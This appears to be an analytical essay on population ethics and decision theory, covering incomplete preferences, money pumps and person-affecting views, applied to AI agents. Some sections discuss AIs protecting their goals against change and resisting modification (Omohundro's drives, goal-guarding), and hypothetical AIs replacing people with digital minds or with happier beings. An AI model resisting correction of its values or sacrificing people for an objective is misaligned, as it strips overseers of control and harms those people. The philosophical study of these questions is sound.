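Frick's approach to foresight would stop this. If the agent keeps counting Act 3 as an option it had, paying and then choosing Act 2 does 85 units of harm, 5 to Adam and 80 to Eve. So the agent refuses to pay and chooses Act 1, leaving Adam at 10 and Eve uncreated. It saves the fee, but the outcomes with and without the fee would both have been better for Adam and would have given Eve a good life.

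Beatpath chooses Act 2 whether or not Act 3 is available, so it gives the agent no reason to sacrifice welfare to remove Act 3 in this case. But the problem returns in the circular case with Adam, Eve and Cain. If the agent settles on Act 1, Adam ends up at 100. If it first gives up 2 units of Adam's welfare to remove Act 3, it must then choose Act 2, which leaves Adam at 103 and the other two at 105. By the agent's own pairwise standards, this is better than the outcome of Act 1.

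Both cases arise because the agent violates Property α: the act it chooses from the full menu becomes wrong when another option is removed. Any rule that accepts a full circle of requirements violates Property α in this way, because whichever act it permits on the full menu is forbidden in one of the pairs. The judgments about Alice don't form such a circle. An agent can hold them, and even Frick's judgments about A, A+ and E, without its choice ever becoming wrong because an option was removed.

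## The case for leaving some outcomes unranked

An agent can rank Alice's worlds the same way on every menu if it stops assuming that it must rank every pair. On this view, World 3 is better than World 2, but World 1 is unranked against both. Because the agent has only one strict preference among the three worlds, its strict preferences are transitive and can't form a circle, though its ranking is incomplete.

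If the agent may choose any world that no available world beats, it makes the same choices about Alice as a harm minimiser. Whether it may choose World 2 still depends on whether World 3 is available, but its ranking of the worlds doesn't. Similarly, the second-fastest runner wins only if the fastest doesn't race, but each runner's speed is the same either way.

### Telling a gap from a tie

As with the jobs in Oslo and Lisbon, a small improvement, or sweetening, can show whether the agent has a gap or a tie. If World 1 and World 2 were tied, an extra unit of welfare for one existing person in World 1 should make the agent prefer World 1. An agent with a gap may still have no preference. Raising Alice's welfare in World 2 from 20 to 80 is a much larger sweetening, yet the agent still doesn't prefer that world to the one without her.

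The test isn't conclusive by itself. An agent with the original, contradictory judgments, on which World 1 ties with both of the others, would give the same answers. It would have no preference between World 1 and either of the others, and would prefer World 3 to World 2. These answers indicate a gap only if we assume the agent's preferences are transitive. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens derive the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

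In the usual examples of incomparability, two different values clash, as when Sartre's student had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. Broome objected that adding a person involves no such clash, so calling the worlds incomparable looks like an evasion. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answers by defining one thing as better than another if we are required to prefer it, and the two as on a par if we may prefer either. One person may then prefer World 3 to World 1 and another the reverse without either being mistaken, but both must prefer World 3 to World 2.

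A separate problem arises if some lives can't be ranked by how good they are for the person living them. Nebel (2019), in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*, imagines identical twins, Cat and Dana. One could be a great philosopher and the other a great artist, and neither life is better than the other. Asthma makes either life slightly worse, but still not worse than the other kind of life without asthma.

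Suppose Cat is the philosopher, Dana is the artist, and both have asthma. If they swapped careers and still had asthma, the outcome would be equally good, since it would contain the same two lives. Curing them both would improve it, so the outcome with swapped careers and no asthma is better than the original. But it isn't better for Cat or for Dana, because neither can compare her new career with her old one. The person-affecting restriction therefore fails even when the same people exist in every outcome. A defender who leaves only questions of existence unranked can avoid this by holding that all welfare levels are comparable.

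### Trading World 3 for World 2

The standard money pump for completeness applies to Alice's case. The agent starts with World 3, in which Alice will be very happy. A trader offers to swap it for World 1, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers to swap World 1 for World 2, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It now has World 2 when it could have kept World 3, which it prefers.

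In Shah's pump, an extra cent was enough to decide the first and third trades. Here, the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either offer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this kind of pump non-forcing and grants that it would be a poor business plan, since an agent that accepts the first offer may well refuse the second. But an agent that flipped a fair coin at each offer would end up with World 2 a quarter of the time.

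Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has turned down World 3 will refuse World 2 and keep World 1. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer World 2 to World 1. The policy also stops Shah's circuit before the last trade. The agent has already turned down World 1 with its money intact, so it won't accept World 1 with $0.98 less.

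Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. It would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. Now suppose the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Both later options are then worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down in the first place.

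The argument needs that foresight. Suppose an agent gives up World 3 for World 1, and an accident then makes World 1 impossible. The agent can now only create Alice at 20 or at 10. Both options are worse than World 3, so the policy forbids both. Thornley would blame such losses on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

### Gustafsson's case for caution

Gustafsson thinks that the agent goes wrong as soon as it gives up World 3. Applied to Alice, the argument runs as follows:

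1. Making both trades is irrational, because the agent ends up with something worse than it could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational. By then World 3 is a sunk cost, and the agent doesn't prefer World 1 to World 2.
4. The first choice must therefore be irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up World 3 is irrational even if the agent goes on to refuse World 2.

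Gustafsson concludes that an agent should keep World 3 whenever giving it up would lead to a choice between Worlds 1 and 2, and uses this principle of precaution to argue for completeness. *Money-Pump Arguments* offers what Gustafsson considers compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a nearly compelling one for continuity. The arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, as Thornley points out, so an agent that can resist the argument for completeness need not accept them either.

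Thornley's policy conflicts with the third step because it lets an option that is no longer available affect what the agent does. Gustafsson defends that step by asking which choice the agent would regret. If it ended up with World 2, it would regret having given up World 3, but it would have no reason to regret the second trade, in which it only turned down something it didn't prefer.

But the sunk-cost fallacy normally consists of accepting a worse future because of something in the past. An agent following Thornley's policy doesn't regard World 1 as worse than World 2, and it uses its past only to choose between options that its preferences don't rank. More strangely, Gustafsson's precaution forbids an agent to give up World 3 even if the agent is certain that it will refuse World 2. Gustafsson replies that this certainty would help only if breaking the plan later were irrational, which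 the third step rules out. That is true, but it gives someone who doubts the third step no reason to accept it.

The pump in Alice's case might also be impossible if people could only have come into existence through the exact history that produced them, because the Alice offered in the second trade would then be a different person from the one the agent gave up in the first. Gustafsson rejects this objection for a related set of trades. Nobody thinks a given person could have died in only one way, and it would be odd to treat the beginning of life differently from its end.

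### Would the agent fill in its gaps?

Even if gaps are rational, an agent might do better without them. John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate this in *Why Not Subagents?* with a pizza they have to share. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. They switch pizzas only if both prefer the new one, so Wentworth blocks a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain by agreeing in advance to allow these switches, because they would then end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

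An agent with gaps about Alice resembles a committee of two. One member holds the total view, and the other ranks World 1 first, then World 3, then World 2. Suppose a coin flip decides which trade the committee can make. If it lands heads, the committee has World 2 and can exchange it for World 1. If it lands tails, the committee has World 1 and can exchange it for World 3.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
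|---|---|---|
| Either member can veto a trade | World 2 | World 1 |
| Both agree in advance to trade | World 1 | World 3 |

World 1 has a probability of one half with or without the agreement, but the agreement replaces World 2 with World 3, so both members gain. If the two trades aren't equally likely, the members can keep the probability of World 1 unchanged by using a random device to decide when to give up their vetoes.

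An agent that made this agreement permanent would have complete preferences, with World 3 first, World 1 second and World 2 last. This ranking fits the view that new lives improve the world only if their welfare is above some level between 20 and 80. The total view ranks World 1 last instead. So even if gaps in an agent's preferences tend to close, the result need not be the total view.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an informal sketch and acknowledge that the committee, oddly, looks ahead when it makes the agreement but not when it trades. Thornley uses this oddity to reply that an agent that always looks ahead can compare whole plans and see that accepting both trades is better than refusing both on each member's ranking. It can reject the worse plan without acquiring any new preference. Under Thornley's general version of this, the Caprice Rule, the agent rules out a plan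 if another available plan is at least as good on all the agent's rankings and better on at least one, then chooses freely among the rest. An agent that never looks ahead won't notice that it could have had World 3, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The argument for completing them is strongest when the agent doesn't look ahead but the designer building it does.

Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can treat each choice as a gamble over what might follow and apply the rule to those gambles. This works if the agent has a reasonable model of its future, though Wentworth doubts that we can learn much from small decision trees about agents in a large and unpredictable world.

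Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalises this defence. Under Petersen's rule, an agent follows a plan only if it is acceptable now and no other currently acceptable plan beat it at an earlier stage. Agents that follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and Petersen proves that this also holds under uncertainty. Ordinary backward induction doesn't guarantee this for an agent with incomplete preferences, because it compares only the options at each step.

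Another worry is that such an agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, since everything it turns down limits what it may choose later. In the Alice case, if the agent gives up World 3 for World 1 and is then unexpectedly offered World 2, it has to refuse, just as if it preferred World 1. But Petersen proves that the agent's choice remains open when no available option is better or worse than any other and none is worse than something it could have had before. Worlds 1 and 3 meet that condition, so the agent can keep choosing either of them unless something better than one of them turns up.

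An agent's choices can also show that it still leaves two outcomes unranked. It might swap World 3 for World 1, swap back, and then decline a version of World 1 that is slightly better for existing people. If it regarded Worlds 1 and 3 as tied, it would have accepted the improved version.

In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks one of many acceptable plans and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it never preferred the hay. Petersen is right about the mule's preferences, but for some purposes only the outcome matters. If an AI with incomplete preferences settled on a single plan for the whole future, it might then create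 as many happy minds as a total utilitarian would. Its person-affecting view would matter only in that it could have chosen another plan.

### When past choices rule out a life

Thornley's policy makes an agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that has turned down World 3 must refuse World 2, while an agent with the same preferences that was never offered World 3 may accept World 2. But in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley counts this kind of dependence on the past against wide views.

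Thornley can consistently hold both positions if rational policies and moral permissions differ. A rational policy helps an agent avoid defeating its own aims, so it should take account of what the agent has already done. Someone who has sold one of two coats has a reason to keep the other, while a stranger with one coat may have no such reason. But a moral permission is supposed to depend on what the act does to people. If an agent creates Alice at 20, her life is the same whether the agent turned down World 3 first or never had that option.

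The policy also differs from a wide view that takes past choices into account when the agent lacked foresight. The argument for the policy applies only to agents that knew what choices they would face. If a woman decided at 25 not to have a child, with no idea that she would want one at 40, she wasn't following a plan she should have known was worse than another. The policy gives her no reason to stay childless, but the wide view may forbid her to have a child who would be less happy than the one she could have had at 25.

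The difference is much smaller for an AI that plans decades ahead and whose preferences are its moral views. If it follows the policy, it will refuse to create Alice because of an option it turned down long ago, just as it would if it thought creating her was wrong. A new system with the same values but no record of that earlier choice would be free to create her. If the first system's refusal reflects a moral truth about Alice, it is hard to see why replacing the system should change that truth. The refusal is easier to regard as a matter of planning, which leaves open what the AI's moral view of creating her is.

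### Broome's greedy neutrality

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, shares the intuition that adding people is neutral, but argues that gaps cannot save it. Suppose that Alice comes to exist with a welfare of 80 and that existing people lose 5 units in total. This outcome is World 3 with a cost of 5. Broome's argument, applied to this case, has three steps:

- World 2 is not worse than World 1, because adding Alice at 20 is neutral.
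- World 3 with a cost of 5 is better than World 2, because the same people exist in both, Alice gains 60 and everyone else together loses 5.
- If World 1 were better than World 3 with a cost of 5, then by transitivity it would be better than World 2. It is not, so World 3 with a cost of 5 is not worse than World 1.

Existing people have lost something, and the only other change was supposed to be neutral. A bad change and a neutral one should add up to a bad change, but here the result is no worse than before. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm.

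Rabinowicz sets out a formula of Broome's that helps to show how much harm a new life can cancel. In this formula, a population's value is the sum of w − ν over everyone in it, where w is a person's welfare and ν is the welfare level at which adding someone leaves the world equally good. On the total view, ν is 0. An agent that leaves some outcomes unranked can instead use a range of values for ν, say from 0 to 100, and count one population as better than another only if its sum is higher for every value in the range.

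Adding n people at welfare w while existing people lose L changes the sum by n(w − ν) − L. If the range starts at 0, the result is worse only when L is at least nw, so creating Alice at 80 can offset any loss of less than 80 to existing people. When ν is 100, a life at 80 counts as −20, so an agent could also impose a loss of up to 20 on existing people to prevent Alice's birth without making the world worse.

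Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" has two meanings. A change that leaves the world exactly as good as before can't cancel anything, but one that merely makes it neither better nor worse can cancel harms and benefits. This distinction removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't preserve what many people wanted from Narveson's slogan, that the happiness of possible people should never help to excuse a loss to actual ones.

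Greediness also affects how we evaluate anything that changes the population. Broome argues that climate change will kill tens of millions of people and will change the size of the population for as long as there are people. If changes in population are neutral in the greedy sense, they will probably cancel out even that harm, making climate change neither good nor bad overall. The same would apply to changes in taxes, schools and road safety, since these all affect who has children. Broome finds this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare.

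Broome's own view has a similar difficulty, because it allows that the neutral level may be vague. Rabinowicz imagines that Adam and Eve fall from 30 and 40 to 3 each, while a hundred new people are added at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the sum of everyone's wellbeing relative to that level rises from 68 to 204, but if it is 3, the sum falls from 64 to 0. If it is indeterminate which level is correct, it is also indeterminate whether the change makes things worse. Only a precise neutral level removes the problem, and the total view has one.

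### Gambles without a preference between outcomes

Gambles present another difficulty for an agent that requires every neutral level to agree. Suppose it can either create Ben at 90 for certain or flip a coin, creating both Ben at 90 and Alice at 80 on heads and nobody on tails. The expected number of new people is one either way, but expected welfare is 90 for the first option and 85 for the second. The first option is therefore better by 5 at every neutral level, and the agent prefers it.

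The agent will turn down the gamble even though it doesn't prefer creating only Ben to either possible result of the coin flip. Creating only Ben is unranked against creating both people, because those outcomes differ only in whether Alice exists, and unranked against creating nobody, because those outcomes differ only in whether Ben exists.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, studies a principle that forbids this, called Negative Dominance. It holds that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that, given some other plausible conditions, agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes can't satisfy both this principle and independence. The conflict doesn't arise for agents with complete preferences.

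Nobody has settled how agents with incomplete preferences should choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) point out that such preferences are widespread in ordinary life, although orthodox theory treats them as irrational. They defend a weak dominance principle that any replacement theory should satisfy, and reject a rival theory for violating it.

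### What an optimizer may do

A couple deciding whether to have a child can do little harm with greedy neutrality, but an AI that can create minds in bulk could do a great deal. Suppose that eight billion people have a welfare of 80 each, or 640 billion in total. An AI could use all their resources to run ten billion digital minds at 80 each, or 800 billion in total, which would reduce everyone now alive to 0. With a neutral range that starts at 0, this result isn't worse than leaving people alone, so the AI is permitted to go ahead. Thornley's policy wouldn't prevent this, because it forbids only outcomes that are worse than something the agent has turned down.

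The total view requires the AI to do this, and a view that counts only a fixed list of existing people forbids it. An AI that leaves the two outcomes unranked may do it or not, and its values give it no reason to prefer either option. The choice then has to depend on something else, such as an operator's instruction or a small saving on electricity.

Broome suggests that neutrality might survive as a claim about our responsibilities. A designer could try to build on this by adding a rule for unranked options: choose whichever is best for existing people. This rule would save the eight billion. But it also brings back the circle in the original judgments about Alice, as these three options show:

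| Option | Existing people | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| P | no change | does not exist |
| Q | gain 1 | 20 |
| R | lose 5 | 80 |

When only two options are available, the AI chooses Q over P because they are unranked and Q is better for existing people. It chooses R over Q because the same people exist in both and Alice gains 60 while the others lose 6. It chooses P over R for the sake of existing people. When all three are available, R rules out Q and the new rule then selects P. Without R, the AI would choose Q, so existing people lose a unit of welfare because of an option the AI does not take.

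## Whether an agent would rewrite its own values

An agent that starts with the ordinary judgments about Alice could move to any of several consistent views, including the total view, a fixed list, and preferences with gaps. Whether it would move at all depends on whether, by its own standards, inconsistency is a reason to change.

An agent that already maximizes expected utility has no inconsistency to fix, and it judges any change to its values by the values it has now. So an agent that counts only the welfare of a fixed list of people has reason to keep that list rather than adopt the total view, and a total utilitarian would refuse to adopt a fixed list because it judges the change by total welfare. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves more generally that an agent that evaluates modifications with its present utility function will not choose to modify that function.

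Other kinds of agent might accept the change, though not because they had discovered a moral mistake. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a "hedonistic" agent, which scores each future by the utility function it will have then. If such an agent counted only the people on a fixed list, it might adopt the total view because ten billion happy strangers would then raise its score. But a function that gives every possible future the highest score would serve it even better, and the paper proves that the agent will choose one if it can. An "ignorant" agent overlooks how a new utility function would affect its later choices, so it may or may not rewrite itself.

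Designers might also build an agent that doesn't protect its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve or tamper with them. A fixed-list agent with such a goal would let its designers install the total view, but wouldn't try to cause the change.

No real agent is a perfect expected-utility maximizer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since the agent has to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures. An AI could therefore have consistent preferences about money and circular ones about possible people. The pressure to become consistent applies only to the preferences that are still inconsistent.

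### Repairing preferences and guarding goals

In *The basic AI drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and to act more and more like rational economic agents. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of someone whose circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago keep them driving round and round, using up time and fuel.

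Markets and natural selection also select against such preferences, but only when a competitor is already exploiting them. A system that can examine its own structure could look for every possible weakness and fix those that don't require too many resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro calls irrationalities "opportunities for self-improvement".

Omohundro goes too far in his talk when he says that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it. But agents with circular preferences are the clearest case of agents open to exploitation, and the ordinary judgments about Alice are circular.

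Omohundro also claims that these systems will protect their goals from change. If an agent that loves books acquired the goal of burning them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. It therefore has a strong reason to make its utility function explicit and protect it.

The talk allows three exceptions. The first is an odd utility function that refers to its own stored value. The second is a utility function that takes up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. A fixed list of eight billion names probably wouldn't qualify, since at 100 bytes a name it would need only 800 gigabytes. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent might adopt a desire to retaliate even when doing so would leave it worse off, and reveal that desire to deter attackers. For similar reasons, a fixed-list agent might commit itself to caring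 about new digital minds if other agents offered the people on its list enough in return.

For an agent with the ordinary judgments about Alice, the two claims conflict. The first implies that it must give up at least one of those judgments, and the second that it will protect what it cares about, which is those same judgments. If it treats neutrality as its goal, it can become consistent by ceasing to care whether Alice has 20 or 80, and if it treats improving lives as its goal, it can give up neutrality instead. Omohundro's argument doesn't favour either change, and the agent will protect whichever it makes. An agent that writes down a fixed list on Monday will refuse the total view on Tuesday, even if another day's thought would have led it to choose that view.

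### Why the agent should mind

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a money pump much like Shah's to argue that an agent should repair circular preferences. A diner with such preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny for one exchange, accepts two more for free, and ends up with the original pizza and a penny less.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, questions that last step in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* The diner lost the penny through exchanges that each seemed worthwhile, so by the diner's own standards the loss is equivalent to a series of improvements. Grace asks why the diner should reform because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

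Grace develops the objection with indifference curves, lines on a graph that connect combinations of goods an agent regards as equally good. A consistent agent's curves never cross. But suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It then has two sets of lines with different slopes, and by moving along a line from each, it can reach any combination of apples and dollars without making an exchange it minds. For example, it can sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2, which leaves it with the same number of apples and a dollar less. If it instead buys for $1 and sells for $2, it gains a dollar. So it is implicitly indifferent to how much money it has. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then it values a loaf at both one apple and two, which makes its preferences about bread inconsistent too.

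The judgments about Alice have the same effect. If existing people give up the full 60 units that the move from World 2 to World 3 is worth, the agent is indifferent at every step of Shah's circuit, however many times it repeats them. An agent that accepts everything its judgments imply is therefore indifferent to any loss. It can judge a switch to the total view as good, bad or neither, depending on which comparisons it uses. The same is true of a change that would make it less coherent.

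Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. But Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and seem to become more coherent over time. A commenter suggested that the incoherence might not spread, as when people refuse to trade sacred values for ordinary ones. An agent that never traded existing people's welfare for Alice's would avoid these circuits, but it also wouldn't give up anything to move her from World 2 to World 3.

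Another reply to Grace uses the example of a prize of plates. The winner can have five lovely plates, those five plus ten ugly ones, or five plates of middling quality. Many people might prefer the second prize to the first because it has more plates, the third to the second because its average quality is higher, and the first to the third because its plates are nicer. Nobody can keep every feature of a situation in mind, so each comparison draws attention to a different one. But if each exchange costs 25 cents, the winner will soon compare the present situation with the one three exchanges earlier and see that the plates are the same and 75 cents are gone, with nothing gained in return.

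That seems the best answer to Grace. After Shah's three trades, the agent has World 1 with $0.98 less, and a direct comparison with where it started clearly shows that it is worse off. Only a chain of other comparisons suggests that the loss doesn't matter. An agent that gives more weight to direct comparisons than to long chains has a reason to stop trading.

However, the agent can stop without changing its view about Alice, by refusing the third trade. The same reply to Grace also suggests that people learn to remove conflicts among their preferences because this lets them satisfy all of them better. That works for a preference about money but not for neutrality about new people, because an agent doesn't satisfy neutrality better by giving it up.

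*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists the conditions an inconsistent agent must meet to become coherent without outside help. It must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. It must also see the potential loss as a reason to become coherent, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make that a priority. An intelligent AI could easily detect the circle in the Alice case, but nobody is likely to offer it a series of trades in possible people, so the expected loss may be tiny. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but it might often be too weak to matter.

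*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) nevertheless defends the view that this pressure exists, but leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes. If the assistant only wants the user to have a good membership and more money, its preferences conflict and it has a reason to change them, although an observer could always suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

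Grace expects agents that reform to end up close to where they started, only less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated wish to ride a dolphin. This seems right for the balls, but it gives no clear answer about Alice. The fixed list changes only one of the three original judgments, that World 3 is better than World 2. The total view changes the other two, since it ranks both of those worlds above World 1. But if Alice could have any whole-number welfare from 1 to 80, the agent would start with 80 judgments that her existence is neutral, which the total view would change, and 3,160 judgments that one level is better for her than another, which the fixed list would change. Which view is closer to the agent's original values depends on how we count the changes, or on how much the agent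 cares about each judgment.

### Training and competition

An agent might become coherent without deciding to. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first, wasting their effort. Others never go in such circles, so they reach favourable situations more often and leave more descendants. Once coherent agents are common, they can seek out incoherent ones and exploit them, which makes the pressure toward coherence much stronger. An AI that trains alone faces weaker pressure, because nothing in its environment is trying to exploit it.

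Coherence also has drawbacks. One commenter compared a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but chooses incoherently on 1% of steps. The faster agent wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps, because its chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake is just over one half. The coherent agent does better in longer tasks, and the comparison also changes if the coherent agent can exploit the other's mistakes.

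*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that developers increasingly train for self-consistency directly, and predicts that the pressure to be consistent will grow when many AI systems work together and must rely on each other's behaviour. This could matter for judgments about possible people. Suppose that three copies of an AI are planning a population of digital minds. One copy adds Alice at a welfare level of 20 because it considers her existence neutral and the plan saves a little electricity. Another uses computing time to raise her to 80, and the third removes her to save electricity again. Together they have completed Shah's circuit without any trader, and wasted the computing time used to improve Alice's life.

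The developers could prevent the waste by training the copies to maximize total welfare, to ignore the welfare of possible people, or to leave Alice alone once any copy has made a decision about her. Selection of this kind disfavors views that lead to waste, and a false moral view can lead to very little.

### From helping these people to increasing welfare

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process that would favour the total view more directly. An agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of its existing values and goals. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which reduces many moral intuitions to a concern for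 welfare.

An AI assistant might go through the process like this:

1. Developers reward the assistant for helping a particular group of users, and it comes to value helping these people.
2. New users arrive. The assistant could add a separate value for each of them, but it is simpler to treat "help these people" as a case of "help people".
3. Two users want incompatible things. "Help people" doesn't determine whom to help, so the assistant adopts a common measure of how well people's lives go and tries to improve them as much as it can.
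4. The assistant has to decide whether to create Alice. Its training never covered such a choice, and its value could now mean either improving the lives of people who will exist anyway or increasing the total amount of welfare. The second needs no rule about who will exist anyway, so an assistant that prefers simple values chooses "increase welfare".

The person-affecting restriction disappears in the fourth step, where it looks like an unnecessary qualification. By the end, the assistant treats helping the original users as just one way of increasing welfare, and it would replace them with happier beings if it could.

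That step is also the one a conservative agent has most reason to resist. Ngo notes that utilitarians have to accept many unwelcome conclusions, and that the view mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. People also seem to systematize their morals more than their other preferences. Hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Ngo expects early AIs with general intelligence to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so have more need to simplify. Models also don't always learn the broader value behind their training. Those tested in the *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) mostly generalized shallow preferences instead.

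Values can also narrow. In Ngo's example, an AI learns to value acquiring resources, then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource, and may end up valuing just money. Similarly, an assistant that began with "help people" and then served the same few customers for years might end up with "help these customers", which is close to a fixed list.

A commenter raised a deeper objection. Suppose an agent understands the world perfectly and loves two people. It may learn to think about whole countries and work to strengthen the economy, because a strong economy is good for those two. It will then act much like someone who cares about everybody. But it treats everybody's welfare as a means of helping the two people, and if strengthening the economy ever harmed them, it would put them first. On this account, people who move from loving their friends to loving humanity have lost track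 of which concern came first, a mistake that a better-designed agent wouldn't make.

Ngo accepted that the agent could keep its original love, but replied that real agents understand the world imperfectly, and that the concepts in their values can stop making sense as they learn more. An agent that cares about one gear in a machine might discover that the gear is constantly losing and gaining atoms. It may then find it simpler to care about whichever gear drives the piston. People who can split or upload their minds raise the same difficulty. An agent that can't tell which of a thousand copies is Anna may find it easier to care about how well the copies' lives go than about which of them is her.

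The commenter last replied that a preference for simplicity would have to be strong enough to override the values it simplified, and that having no values would be simplest. This seems to be the main issue. Systematization gives an agent a reason to drop the restriction only if the agent already cares a great deal about simplicity, or badly wants an answer in cases its old values don't cover. Even then, "improve the lives of everyone alive today" is a simple rule, so a preference for simplicity would count only slightly against it, though it would count heavily against a list of the same eight billion people by name.

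### Agents whose values depend on context

Some writers doubt that intelligent systems have the kind of goals that Omohundro and Ngo expect them to end up with. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions, as they seem to be in people and animals, rather than fixed final goals. An agent with such values might be neutral about creating Alice but care a great deal about her once she is going to exist. Its attitude changes with the situation and isn't derived from a single ranking of worlds.

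Defenders of this picture ask whether you would take a pill that turned you into an expected-utility maximizer, replacing all your loyalties, tastes and principles with one fixed function. If your values are complex, and losing even a small part of them would be bad, the result would be terrible by your present standards. An AI with malleable values would have the same reason not to turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer or build a successor that was one.

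This is Omohundro's argument about protecting goals, applied to an agent that doesn't yet have a utility function. An agent's present values might give it a reason to resist becoming coherent, which is an unexpected answer to Grace's question. The agent can still avoid obvious waste by refusing trades that would leave it worse off than an option it has already turned down.

A critic replied that the change could happen gradually. If some parts of a mind work together while others get in each other's way, the cooperating parts will achieve more and may slowly take over. The critic also asked what would happen if people could take many pills, each changing a single value. The defender of malleable values admitted to wanting some of these pills, to weaken desires that interfered with more important aims. Most such pills would probably make people more coherent, even if nobody took them for that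 reason.

The argument from the pill shows that an agent needn't accept a complete replacement of its values to fix one conflict. But the argument applies equally to everything the agent values, including its wish to make Alice's life better and its neutrality about whether she exists. When those two conflict, the agent has to decide which matters more, and refusing the pill doesn't help it decide. An agent that rarely met the conflict could leave it unresolved indefinitely, but this would be harder for one that designed new minds every day.

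### What would make the restriction a mistake

For an agent to be mistaken in caring only about certain people, it must have some further standard that this concern fails to meet. People who think a consistent AI would adopt the total view often mean it would discover that its neutrality about creating new people was an error, which assumes it has such a standard. Without one, the AI would only be changing its preferences, like a chess program that came to prefer draughts.

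A moral fact could be such a standard. If happy lives make the world better, an agent that denies this has a false belief. But the agent will correct its behaviour only if it wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. An agent that simply wants the people on its list to flourish could learn that the total view is true and behave as before.

Even an agent that wanted the moral truth couldn't count on consistency to find it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) considers the worry that a system that makes its beliefs more coherent might settle on a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. It answers that knowledge from earlier training rules out most of these, and that some agents also get feedback from their environment, but it leaves open whether this is enough to select a single best result. Ethics seems a harder case, because no experiment shows whether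 World 3 is better than World 1, and language models learn from human writing that contains both the total view and its rivals.

There may be no moral facts for an agent to find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone who believes there are none should still try to fit their moral intuitions to a neat theory, when there are no facts for the theory to describe. Carlsmith's best guess is that ethics is an especially general form of deciding what to do. On that view, an agent that gives up neutrality is deciding what to care about. It might later regret the decision, but no moral fact would make the decision incorrect.

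An agent could also be committed to having simple values. If it then finds that its concern for existing people depends on a complicated set of exceptions, it has failed by its own standard. This is a real sense of "error", but only for agents with that commitment. For example, someone who loves her own children more than other people's isn't mistaken merely because equal love would be easier to describe.

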